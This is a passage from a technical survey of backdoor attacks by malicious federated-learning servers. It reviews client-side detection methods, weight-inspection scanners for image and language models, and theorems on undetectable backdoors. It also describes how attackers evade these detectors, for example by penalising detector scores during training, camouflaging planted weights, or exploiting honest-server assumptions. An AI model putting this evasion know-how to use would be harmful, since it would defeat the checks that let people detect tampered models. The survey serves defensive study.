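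Qi and colleagues tested some detectors on subnet replacement, outside federated learning. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model predict a given class. It found a small pattern matching the real trigger in a model backdoored through poisoned training data, but in a model with a replaced subnet it found only a large, vaguely bird-like pattern, much like the one it found in a clean model. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean inputs don't activate, was also ineffective. STRIP, which screens inputs while the model is in use, sometimes worked when the trigger was a fixed patch.

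These results give some indirect support to the claim that DABS is hard to detect, at least for older detectors. But *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) points out that attacks of this kind, including subnet replacement, were designed to be effective without thorough attention to defences that examine the weights. The claim is therefore mostly untested.

### Why defences against clients do not carry over

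The usual defence against malicious clients is robust aggregation, in which the server compares the updates and limits the influence of any that look abnormal. Clipping shrinks updates that are too large. The Krum rule picks the single update closest to its neighbours, and other rules take the median of each weight instead of the average.

Recent versions can be very effective. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) proposes a filter called FedMAST, which calculates 22 features of each update, such as its size, its direction and how the change is spread over the layers. It compares these with the other updates in the round and with updates it accepted earlier. Six further features track whether a client is drifting slowly in one direction. The researchers then designed an attack to evade FedMAST. Over 200 rounds, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against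 plain averaging, 32.84% against an older defence called FLAME, and 1.53% against FedMAST.

None of this protects the clients from the server, because such a defence relies on assumptions that a malicious operator can break.

#### The attack arrives as a client's update

A filter of this kind examines client updates, so it has nothing to examine if the operator edits the global model directly. Li, Wang and colleagues made the same argument about poisoned starting models, but they didn't test any defences.

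*Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024) gives the best measurements of this, although the server operator is again the victim of an outsider who has corrupted the model that generates the server's synthetic data. This time, the server also uses the poisoned data to refine the global model after every aggregation.

The researchers tried seven defences. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients that had similar data, the backdoor succeeded 96.36% of the time without any defence. The rate was 95.53% with a limit on the size of updates, 96.32% with Krum and 96.39% with another filter, SignGuard. An attack from a malicious client in the same system succeeded only 3.96% of the time without any defence, even though the client had amplified its update.

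Some defences did reduce the backdoor's success rate in other settings. For news articles, in a small federation whose clients had similar data, clipping combined with random noise reduced it from 76.07% to 40.25%, but also lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. Pruning reduced it to 37.81% and lowered accuracy by only 0.31 points. Pruning is also the most useful of the seven defences against a malicious server, because it works on the finished model and needs only clean data. A hospital could prune its own copy without trusting the server. On images, though, the backdoor still succeeded more than 60% of the time after pruning.

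In these experiments the server ran every filter honestly. A malicious operator would have at least as much opportunity as the outsider did, so the results probably understate the problem.

#### The server runs the filter and uses the result

Researchers often state openly that they assume an honest server. *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2020) specifies that "the server is honest" and does not manipulate the aggregate. *FAROS* (2026), a defence, assumes that attackers cannot interfere with the server's aggregation procedure. Both assumptions are reasonable for studying malicious clients, but they rule out a malicious operator by definition.

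An operator could switch the filter off or overwrite its result, just as they could overwrite a plain average. A tester who found that the filter's source code worked as published could therefore reassure the hospitals about one another, but not about the operator. A proof that the server applied the filter correctly could provide some of that missing reassurance, but it would not rule out a backdoor already present in the starting model.

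The operator could also use the filter as an excuse to exclude an honest client. Robust aggregation inevitably rejects some honest updates, because clients with unusual data look abnormal. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word predictor using medians instead of averages, its accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2% without any attack. An administrator who wanted to exclude the third hospital could raise its anomaly score and record the exclusion as a security measure.

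#### The attacker cannot see how the filter is set

Subramanian and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how FedMAST works in general but cannot see its thresholds, its stored history or the honest updates in the current round. A server operator can normally see all of these, and can therefore test poisoned updates from fake clients against the real filter until one passes. This is much easier than guessing from outside.

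A server operator can also change what the filter regards as normal. FedMAST builds its history from updates it has accepted and stores that history on the server. An operator who edited it could make poisoned updates look typical and honest ones look strange. Some other defences compare updates with a small, trusted dataset, but that dataset is also on the server, as are the logs that an investigator would use to trace a malicious client.

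#### Honest clients are in the majority

A filter that looks for outliers works only if most of the updates in a round are honest, which FAROS explicitly assumes. This assumption is usually safe if clients are chosen at random. For example, if 20 out of 100 clients are dishonest and the server draws ten at random, the dishonest ones make up half or more of the round only about 2.5% of the time. But an operator who picks the participants, or invents them, can give the dishonest ones a majority in every round. The honest updates would then be the outliers, and the filter would remove them.

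Some recent designs drop the assumption of a single trusted server. *PRoVeFL* (2026), for instance, divides the work among two or more servers and assumes that some of them may discard updates, alter them or send out incorrect global models. It still requires at least one server to be honest. This could suit a group of banks that each run a server, but it doesn't help if the same administrator has root access to all the servers.

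### Where the server is at a disadvantage

#### It lacks the clients' data

A malicious client has real examples of the task, but a server operator may have none. DABS works without them by using an artificial trigger that a tiny network can learn from unrelated images. A backdoor with a naturally occurring trigger is harder to build this way.

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan et al., 2026) gives an example from video surveillance. Four agencies jointly train a model to spot incidents such as robberies. One agency is malicious and labels its own videos of low-light incidents as normal, so the model learns to overlook crimes in the dark. Nobody has to alter a video later to trigger the backdoor. A server operator would need similar footage to get the same result.

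How much this matters depends on who controls the server. An outsourced coordinator or an intruder may have no suitable data, and may be unable to measure how much the tampering has reduced accuracy. A bank that runs the server for its consortium has its own transaction data. Servers also sometimes hold real data for testing. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, the server held a fifth of the videos as a test set.

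#### Every recipient can examine its model

A malicious client sends its poisoned update only to the server, and secure aggregation hides the individual update even from the server. An operator who edits the global model has to send the edited model to the clients in the next round. In a small consortium, every member then has a copy of the evidence that it can keep, test and show to an expert.

Sending different models to different clients reduces this risk, at least during training. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) describes a server that does so within a single round, although its aim is to steal data.

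A copy of the global model is useful only to a client that examines it. *No More Guessing* (2026), which presents another data-stealing attack by a malicious server, assumes that clients trust the server and apply its parameters without verifying them.

#### Later training may wear the backdoor away

Honest clients can gradually erase an operator's backdoor as they continue to train on clean data. Li, Wu and Wang tested this with a federation of ten clients. The attack success rate fell to about 10% over 50 rounds when the poisoned data went only into the starting model, but stayed above 80% when the server also used poisoned data to refine the model after each round. In the earlier study by Li, Wang and colleagues, backdoors faded only slightly over the same number of rounds, so how fast they fade evidently depends on the set-up.

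Attackers can also make a backdoor last by putting the malicious changes into weights that honest training rarely updates, as Kaur and colleagues did. When their malicious agency attacked intermittently, the backdoor's success rate peaked at 56.7% but stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after the attack ended. Attacking continuously produced a higher peak of 77.1%, but at the setting that changed the fewest weights, the success rate fell below 25% after 53 rounds, compared with 250 for the intermittent attack.

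Other client attacks have lasted longer. *SPA* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack stopped, in a system with no defence. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the malicious clients left after round 400, and the backdoor remained stable for over 1,000 rounds of honest training even though the server used the FLAME defence. Older attacks faded under the same conditions. A server operator with suitable data could probably adapt these methods, so clients shouldn't rely on honest training to remove a backdoor.

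The operator can also keep replanting the backdoor. Sun and colleagues did this every ten rounds, so their results don't show how long one replacement would last. Replanting gives the clients more chances to notice a sudden change, but it may also help the attacker. When the clients had similar data, repeated replacement reduced accuracy much less than a single replacement at the end, possibly because the honest clients' training adjusted the rest of the network to the planted path.

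Fading isn't a problem if the operator tampers with the released model instead. In the DABS experiments, a single replacement at the end succeeded between 96.84% and 100% of the time. When the clients had similar data, the replacement reduced accuracy by 3.29 points with the white patch and 7.85 with the logo. When they had different data, the loss was only 0.28 and 0.54 points, so Sun and colleagues' description of the loss as unacceptable is true only of the runs with similar data. A client that had kept the last model from training would probably notice a drop of nearly eight points in the released version, but it could easily attribute a drop of half a point to compression or chance.

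## What clients can learn by testing the model they receive

A client that suspects the server can test the model it received using only its own data and any older versions it has kept. It can compare the number of mistakes the new model makes with earlier rounds and watch for odd behaviour when training starts. It can also ask other clients whether they received the same file. These tests should detect crude sabotage and several known methods of data theft, but they are much less likely to detect a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary accuracy.

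### Voting on each new model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, proposed that clients vote on every new global model. They wanted to catch backdoors from malicious clients without looking at individual updates, so that the system could still use secure aggregation. Each round has a validation stage:

1. The server picks some validating clients at random and sends them the new model along with about 20 earlier ones that passed the vote.
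2. Each validator runs all these models on its own labelled data. For every class, it records how often the model misses members of that class and how often it wrongly puts other examples there.
3. The validator works out how much each error rate changed from one model to the next. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per step.
4. The validator compares the latest change with the earlier ones, using a measure of how isolated a point is from its nearest neighbours. If the latest change is more isolated than recent ones were on average, it votes to reject the model.
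5. The server discards the model if enough validators reject it.

For example, suppose a client has 500 photographs, and the share that the model wrongly labels "bird" has never moved by more than 0.4 percentage points between rounds. If it suddenly rises by three points, or 15 photographs, the client will probably vote to reject.

The method relies on backdoors having side effects. In the main experiment, a malicious client taught the model to label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. None of the validators had such pictures, so they could detect the backdoor only through the damage it did to other classifications.

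With ten validators, five votes needed for rejection and 20 earlier models, the clients caught every backdoor on CIFAR-10 and rejected between 2.1% and 2.9% of clean models. When the server ran the same test alone on its own small dataset, it also caught every backdoor but rejected between 11% and 19% of clean models. On a set of handwriting samples, the clients made no errors of either kind, but the attack there mislabelled an entire class, which is much easier to detect.

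These rates come from only 15 poisoned models per setting, and they depend heavily on how many earlier models the validators use. The clients missed every attack on the handwriting model when they used ten earlier models, and between 20% and 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 when they used 30.

Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the vote and adjusted the backdoor until it passed on the attacker's own data. The clients still caught at least 89% of these attacks, because the attacker could not predict how the model would behave on everyone else's data.

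Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) retested BaFFLe in *CrowdGuard* and got a much worse result. Their attacker trained the model with an added penalty for abnormal behaviour, and the backdoor worked 80% of the time despite the vote. They argue that a competent attacker will always try to keep predictions on ordinary data unchanged, which are all that BaFFLe examines. Their test was somewhat harsh because it began after 100 rounds of training, while Andreina and colleagues waited at least 500 for the model to settle. But the result still matters here because a server operator can choose when to attack.

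### When the attacker counts the votes

BaFFLe assumes an honest server. A malicious operator could ignore the votes or, more subtly, pick fake clients as validators, or send the validators a clean model and everyone else a poisoned one. The operator also supplies the earlier models, and could send ones that already contain the backdoor so that the newest model looks normal.

A client can still run the local test without the server's cooperation by saving each global model it receives and making the comparison itself. The models in these experiments were about 10 MB each, so a hospital would need only about 200 MB to store the history. A phone that joins two rounds out of 3,000 would receive too few models to build a history.

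One client's verdict is much less reliable than the vote. When the attacker adjusted the backdoor to evade detection, most of the poisoned models were rejected by at least five of the ten validators, but some honest validators were fooled. Andreina and colleagues allow for up to half of the honest validators being wrong. Institutions could regain some of the vote's reliability by sending their verdicts directly to each other and counting them without the server.

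The test works by detecting a change from earlier, clean models. If the starting model already contains the backdoor, so does the clients' saved history, and no round shows a sudden jump. Andreina and colleagues poisoned the model at rounds 100 and 300, switched the defence on at round 530, and found that it caught nearly all later attacks. But on CIFAR-10 the early backdoors had faded almost at once, so they barely affected the baseline. The poisoned starting models that Li, Wang and colleagues studied kept their backdoors through 50 rounds of honest training.

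The test may also be too coarse to detect the DABS attack, which reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points when the server repeated it. On a client's 500 images, that is about two extra mistakes, which the client would struggle to distinguish from the usual variation between rounds. However, nobody has tested BaFFLe against DABS.

### Looking inside the clients' models

CrowdGuard, Rieger and colleagues' system, tries to catch backdoors that don't affect the final answer. Its clients vote on each other's locally trained models before the server averages them. Each client runs its own data through every local model and records the output of every layer. It then measures how much these outputs differ from those of the current global model, using its own local model to judge how much difference is normal.

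The client then runs statistical tests on the differences. If the models split into two groups, it marks the smaller group as poisoned, removes it and tests the rest again. Repeating this helps when different attackers have planted different backdoors. The server sorts the clients' votes into two clusters, discards the smaller one and takes the most common verdict among the remaining votes.

In the standard experiment, nine of 20 clients were malicious, and CrowdGuard identified every poisoned model without rejecting a clean one. It did equally well with 49 malicious clients out of 100, and when no two clients had data from the same class. The only exception was the first round of training from random weights. The paper's text says CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but its results table implies it rejected every clean one. Either way, the attack did not implant the backdoor.

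Sharing local models would normally expose private data, so CrowdGuard keeps them inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas meant to keep out even a machine's administrator. The clients and the server check which program is running in each other's isolated areas before sending anything. Checking 20 models this way took a client about 30 seconds.

Rieger and colleagues consider only malicious servers that try to steal data. In their analysis, the attacker who plants backdoors controls only clients, and fewer than half of them. If the isolated area on the server works as intended, the hardware, not the test, prevents an administrator from falsifying the votes or the average.

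CrowdGuard's test would miss a server that adds a backdoor to the global model after averaging, because the clients examine only each other's models. Every honest client would start the next round from the edited model, and its local model would probably inherit the backdoor. CrowdGuard looks for models that differ from the rest, so it would have no outlier to detect. A client can't easily apply the same method to the global model either, because the method compares a group of models and each round produces only one global model.

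### Catching a server that steals data

The closest direct evidence on detecting a malicious server comes from research on data theft. In these attacks, the server alters the model's weights so that a client's update reveals its training examples, and the client has to notice the change before it returns the update.

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested four such attacks, none of which changes the network's structure. Their signals include the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on an example, and the gradient, which is the change to the weights that would reduce that loss. The gradient therefore determines the client's update.

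| Attack | What the server does to the model | What the client can see |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-MIA | Makes all the neurons in a layer compute the same quantity with different cut-offs, which sorts the examples into separate bins | Nearly identical neurons and suspiciously regular settings |
| Paired weights | Arranges neurons in opposing pairs so that at most one of each pair responds | Neurons that are multiples of each other |
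| SEER | Trains the model together with a secret decoder that can pick one example out of a batch | Much smaller gradients than before |
| Geminio | Trains the model to react strongly to examples that match a description, such as "any weapons" | Very high losses on some examples |

The first two attacks leave a pattern in the weights that ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce. To catch the other two, the client compares the new model with the one it trained in the last round it joined. It raises an alarm if at least two of four loss checks fail, for example if the largest loss has risen more than tenfold and over a tenth of the examples now have unusually high losses. The client separately checks whether the size or variety of the gradients has collapsed.

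Carletti and colleagues tested 22 combinations of attack, dataset, model and federation size, all with clients that had different data. The clients detected every attack in all 22. The false alarm rate was below 1% in 19, but reached 33.9% and 24.3% in two of the ten-client federations. With less sensitive settings, those two rates fell to 4.1% and 3.7%, and the clients still detected almost every attack.

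These results are impressive, but the attackers had not tried to evade these particular checks, and Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that a future attacker could try to make the altered model behave like the previous one. The client also needs a trustworthy model for comparison. The checks for SEER and Geminio still distinguished attacks from normal rounds very well when only 30% of the clients took part in each round, but detection would be much harder for a client that took part in only two rounds out of 3,000.

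Wang and Li (2025) are even more optimistic. In *Hear No Evil*, they argue that a data-stealing server can't be both effective and hard to detect in a realistic system. Some attacks insert a new layer, which common machine-learning software will reject or ignore because it doesn't match the client's copy of the network. SEER depends on batch normalisation, which links the examples in a batch and which many modern networks no longer use. In ordinary federated averaging, each client trains for many steps, which tends to overwrite the server's alterations.

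They nevertheless propose a detector. Before the main training begins, the client takes five practice training steps on 128 of its own examples and records simple statistics, such as the average and largest weight, for the layers that attackers usually alter. It then calculates how many standard deviations each statistic has moved from its recent history. The check takes less than a second.

The evidence for this detector is thin. Scores stayed below 4,000 in one normal training run and peaked at about 97 billion under one attack, which blanks out most of the final layer. But Wang and Li give no overall detection or false alarm rates, and they report no scores for SEER, the attack they describe as hardest to spot. Carletti and colleagues tested SEER, and their clients always detected it.

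### Planting a marker to test the averaging

A client can also test whether the server is averaging honestly. *Poison to Detect* (El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini, 2025) studied a server that sends most clients the proper average but sends a chosen client a model built only from that client's updates. This model gradually memorises the client's data, which makes the data easier to steal.

A client can check whether the server is combining its update with those of other clients by planting a marker in its own training data. It deliberately mislabels a few examples, or adds a small patch to some images and gives them a fixed label. After the next aggregation, it tests whether the global model has learned the same mistake. Suppose the client's own model gives the planted label 95% of the time. If the new global model does so 20% of the time, the other clients' updates have diluted the marker as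 expected. If it still does so 90% of the time, the server has probably returned something close to the client's own model.

When the server targeted one client, El Mestari and colleagues detected the attack within one or two rounds, with F1 scores of up to 0.7. The method is useful as an early warning, but it still makes many errors. The client doesn't need to contact other clients, and the method works even when the server's update rule makes simple comparisons between successive models unreliable.

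The marker shows how much weight the client's own update received, not whether the server added something else. An operator who computes the correct average and then inserts a backdoor would dilute the marker by the normal amount. A client with a large share of the data might be able to tell if the server left out its update. The third hospital in the earlier example should count for 60% of the average, so it would have reason to worry if its marker vanished completely. The first hospital, with 10%, should expect its marker to fade even if the server included its update.

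### Would a backdoor set off the same alarms?

Loss checks would probably detect an untargeted attack, because it makes the model worse on ordinary data, which is what they measure. They are less likely to detect a backdoor, because the attacker needs the model to keep working normally. The attacker also has no reason to distort the gradients, unlike a data-stealing server, which needs the client's gradients to reveal particular examples and can sacrifice the model's accuracy for a round to get them.

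Under Carletti and colleagues' standard thresholds, one loss check fails when more than 10% of the client's examples have unusually high losses. If a DABS backdoor causes two extra mistakes among 500 images, at most 0.4% of the examples have moved from right to wrong, well below that threshold. A single bad mistake could make the check on the largest loss fail, but a second check would also have to fail. The gradient checks fail on changes such as a drop of more than half in the average gradient size, and there is no obvious reason to expect a backdoor to cause such changes.

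The weight checks would also struggle to detect a small edit. One of them calculates what share of a layer's neurons are mathematically independent and raises an alarm if the share falls below 80%. If an attacker overwrites one neuron in a layer of 512 independent neurons, along with its incoming and outgoing links, one row and one column of the layer's table of weights change. This can reduce the number of independent neurons by at most two, so the share would still be at least 510/512, or 99.6%.

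El Mestari and colleagues argue that direct rewriting of the model should be easier to detect than their own biased averaging, because it departs sharply from normal training. They don't test this claim, and although it may be true of wholesale replacement, DABS rewrites less than 0.05% of a large network. Wang and Li's detector tracks the largest value in certain layers, so it might flag planted weights that were unusually large, but nobody seems to have tried it on a backdoor. The perfect detection rates for data theft are therefore not evidence that clients would catch poisoning.

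A client has a much better chance of detecting a backdoor if its own data contain the trigger. If the backdoor affects all green cars, a client with many photographs of green cars will see the model classify them as birds. An artificial trigger such as a logo won't appear in anyone's test data by accident, so the client would have to search for it using weight inspection methods.

### Checking that everyone received the same model

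Clients can detect some attacks without understanding the model, by comparing hashes of their copies. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends verifying that all clients received the same model. The main reason is an attack described in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, in which a malicious server defeats secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients.

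The attack uses a common type of neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is zero or negative. The server can make such neurons output zero for every example by setting the right weights to zero. Training then changes nothing, so the client's update is zero. If the server sends this model to every hospital except the first, the secure sum reveals the first hospital's update, just as it would if the others were fake clients sending zeros. The attack works with any number of clients.

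Comparing hashes exposes both this attack and a backdoor sent to only one hospital. The hospitals have to compare before returning their updates to prevent data theft, but they can prevent harm from a backdoor by comparing at any time before they use the model.

The comparison fails if the server controls the messages. Suppose the first hospital's hash begins with a91f and the other two hospitals' hashes begin with 77c2. If the hospitals exchange hashes through the server, it can send the first hospital a91f as the others' hash, and send the others 77c2 as the first hospital's hash. All three would conclude that their copies match.

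The hospitals can avoid this by phoning each other. They could also send digitally signed hashes through the server, which could not alter them without breaking the signatures. But they would need to get each other's signing keys from another source, because a server that distributes the keys could invent both the keys and the hospitals they supposedly belong to. The server could also withhold a message, so the hospitals would have to treat a missing hash as a failed check. That rule is practical for three hospitals but not for mobile phones, which often drop out.

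Spot checks don't help much if the server targets one phone. If 100 out of 6,500 phones in a round publish hashes of the models they received, the chance that the targeted phone is among them is about 1.5%. Every phone would need to check its own copy against a public record that the server can't change depending on which phone reads it.

A backdoor sent to everyone, as in DABS, still passes all these checks. But if the hashes match, one hospital can examine its copy thoroughly on behalf of the whole group.

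### False alarms in a large population

Even a very accurate test produces many false alarms if enough clients run it. Suppose every phone in a system the size of the Japanese Gboard project tests each model it receives. With 6,500 phones per round and 3,000 rounds, the phones would run 19.5 million tests. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which is typical of Carletti and colleagues' runs with 100 clients, they would raise about 19,500 false alarms, or 6.5 per round.

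Now suppose the server sends a data-stealing model to ten phones, and all ten detect it. Only ten of roughly 19,510 alarms are genuine, or about one in 2,000, so any given alarm is almost certainly false. An alarm would be more likely true than false only if the false alarm rate were below about one in two million. Carletti and colleagues' worst-case rate after adjusting the settings was 4.1%, which would produce about 800,000 false alarms.

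False alarms would be much easier for five banks to handle. Even at a rate of 4.1% per bank, they would together see about one false alarm every five rounds, and their staff could investigate each one by comparing hashes and retesting saved models.

Testing on many phones can also help detect poisoning if the server sends them all the same model. Suppose a backdoor disturbs the model just enough to increase the alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. No single phone's result would be conclusive, but the number of alarms in that round would jump from about 6.5 to 65. An ordinary change in training might cause a similar jump, because the phones all test the same model and their errors are not independent. Someone would also have to collect the alarms, and in the usual design the phones can report only to the server.

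## Whether inspecting the weights can reveal a hidden backdoor

In backdoor research, "white-box" refers to access to a model's weights, whereas in software testing it refers to tests designed with the source code in view. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a black-box auditor as one who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and a white-box auditor as one who has every weight and even the training data.

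In ordinary federated learning, every client has the weights because it needs them to train the model. A hospital can therefore inspect the global model without the administrator's permission or access to the server's code. It doesn't have the other hospitals' data, but it may have saved earlier versions of the model, which auditors in most of this research lack.

### Reconstructing the trigger

One approach is to work backwards from the model to a pattern that would activate the backdoor. Neural Cleanse, one of the detectors that Qi and colleagues tried on subnet replacement, did this for images in 2019. Following the description by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, a client could apply it like this:

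1. The client picks a class, such as "bird", and starts with a blank pattern.
2. It uses the model's gradients to adjust the pattern until adding it to ordinary photographs makes the model label nearly all of them as birds. It keeps the pattern as small as possible.
3. It repeats the search for every other class.
4. It flags the model if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest.

If nine classes need patterns of 150 to 200 pixels and "bird" needs only 12, somebody has probably planted a small patch as a trigger. Comparing pattern sizes this way can miss triggers that are spread thinly over the whole picture. Two later detectors, FeatureRE and UNICORN, also search the network's internal features.

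The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes trigger reconstruction as "arguably the most successful approach" of those tested, especially on larger models, although it needs a lot of computing power.

However, recent attacks evade the image detectors. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) created a backdoor by strengthening a direction that the network already used to tell two classes apart, instead of adding a new one. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations of model, dataset and classes. Choudhary and colleagues tested all three detectors on a different attack. On average, the detection rate was only 0.12 higher than the false alarm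 rate. A perfect detector would have a difference of 1, and guessing would give 0.

A trigger that works doesn't prove tampering, as Dao and colleagues' tests of adjustable triggers showed. Reese and colleagues report that clean models often develop "natural Trojans", such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit in much the same way. In one of Eggen and colleagues' tests, the optimised trigger worked 96% of the time on the clean model. A hospital can check for this by trying the trigger on a model it trained alone.

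### Unusual neurons and activations

A client can also look for the parts of the network that carry the backdoor. A neuron that responds only to the trigger is mostly inactive on ordinary data, so the client can run its own examples through the model and list the neurons that rarely activate. Fine-Pruning relies on this, but it failed against the technique behind DABS.

The connections between neurons may be more revealing. A simple script could look for the exact zeros that DABS leaves around its planted path, at least in a released model that nobody has trained further. But an operator who expected this check could replace those zeros with small random numbers. Khilar (2026) found in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that this kind of camouflage defeated a similar check for weights that training had left completely unchanged.

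Researchers have made progress on recognising backdoors in language models as they activate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers worked even when their training examples did not contain the trigger. They could protect a bank while it uses a model, but they can't reveal beforehand whether the model has a backdoor, because a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

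A suspicious neuron's role is also easy to misread. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models that switch from English to another language when the input contains certain trigger words. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. Switching off selected features suppressed the behaviour, but a feature that responds strongly to the trigger may only reflect the text or the output language rather than cause the switch. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance, which a client would not.

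### Classifiers trained on clean and poisoned models

Instead of searching for a particular trigger, an auditor can train a classifier to recognise poisoned models. Reese and colleagues describe how one TrojAI team did this:

1. The team starts with a collection of models that it knows to be clean or poisoned.
2. It summarises each layer's weights with statistics such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions.
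3. It trains an ordinary classifier on these statistics and applies it to new models.

The AUC was 0.99 for two sets of malware detectors but 0.72 for a third. It was 0.95 for a set of language-processing models and 0.75 for models that locate objects in images. Detection also tended to get worse as models grew, probably because a large network has more spare capacity to spread the backdoor across. Khilar cites a similar decline for language models, from an AUC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

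A consortium would struggle to assemble the examples needed to train a classifier. One method that Khilar discusses used 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model. Five banks with a small fraud model could perhaps produce that many using synthetic data, but a classifier trained on known attacks may not recognise a new one. An edit as small as the one in DABS might also barely change a layer's average statistics.

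### Scanners for language models

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. That seems too pessimistic for small and medium-sized models, because several scanners have since done well on them, at least against attackers who did not try to evade detection.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text. It generates text from the suspect model to look for possible pieces of the trigger, then tests these candidates. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with up to 14 billion parameters and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, however, and a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

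The scanner may also depend on triggers with fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. If a server operator writes a backdoor directly into the weights, there may be no poisoned training text for the model to memorise.

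Khilar's method compares weights without running the suspect model. It needs a trusted earlier version and about five clean models fine-tuned from that version. The auditor subtracts the trusted weights from the suspect ones and measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token (a word or part of a word). Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so the auditor then checks how unusual each token's score is compared with its scores in the clean models.

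In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

Khilar then designed attacks against the method. In one, the attacker added the detector's score as a penalty during training. The method found none of the resulting backdoors, which still worked every time, and the model lost no ordinary accuracy. In another, the attacker left the inspected layers untrained and filled them with noise, which also reduced detection to zero. A server operator could easily do either, because the method is public.

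In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a script summarise the weight changes on one page and asked a large language model (LLM) to review the summary. The backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address. The LLM flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it correctly described the malicious change in all 40. But it found none of 12 backdoors that altered only one character of the address.

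Inspecting the weights also revealed none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that developers can train instead of the whole model. This is a serious gap for federated learning, where sending only an adapter saves a lot of bandwidth. Running the model worked better. When shown which words the update had made more likely on six ordinary tasks, the reviewer caught 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 full models. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about either check.

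A bank could adapt these comparisons to federated learning by treating a saved global model as the trusted version. If it believed that round 200 was clean, it could examine the changes up to round 210 and produce clean models for comparison by training the round 200 version on its own data. Nobody seems to have tested this. The method would also miss a backdoor already in the saved model.

### What the undetectability theorems prove

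All these detectors have failed against some attack, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models no practical detector can succeed. In the paper, a malicious trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from one that honest training would have produced. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

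The guarantee depends on the type of model, what the auditor can see, and an unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. Choudhary and colleagues later extended it to more realistic networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) did the same.

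| Result | Models covered | What the auditor has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine networks | One hidden layer of random Fourier features | All weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU networks | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | All weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |
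| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network whose honest version is also obfuscated | Architecture and all weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers ending in fully connected layers | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and constrained later layers | All weights and unlimited computing power | None for undetectability |

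#### With query access only

The backdoor that can be added to any classifier uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model, which reads part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. In a loan application, the signature might occupy the last digits of several numbers. An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the model behaves normally. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's output and approves the loan.

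The backdoor designed by Goldwasser and colleagues requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and which most of modern cryptography assumes. An auditor who sends queries can't find a single input on which the tampered model differs from the original. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the part of the network that checks inputs for the trigger, and Eggen and colleagues think someone inspecting the weights would easily find it. Even then, the inspector could not produce a working trigger without the secret key.

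#### With the full weights

The stronger results cover much simpler networks. A random Fourier feature network classifies an input x by the sign of

w_1 × cos(2π(g_1·x + b_1)) + … + w_m × cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m))

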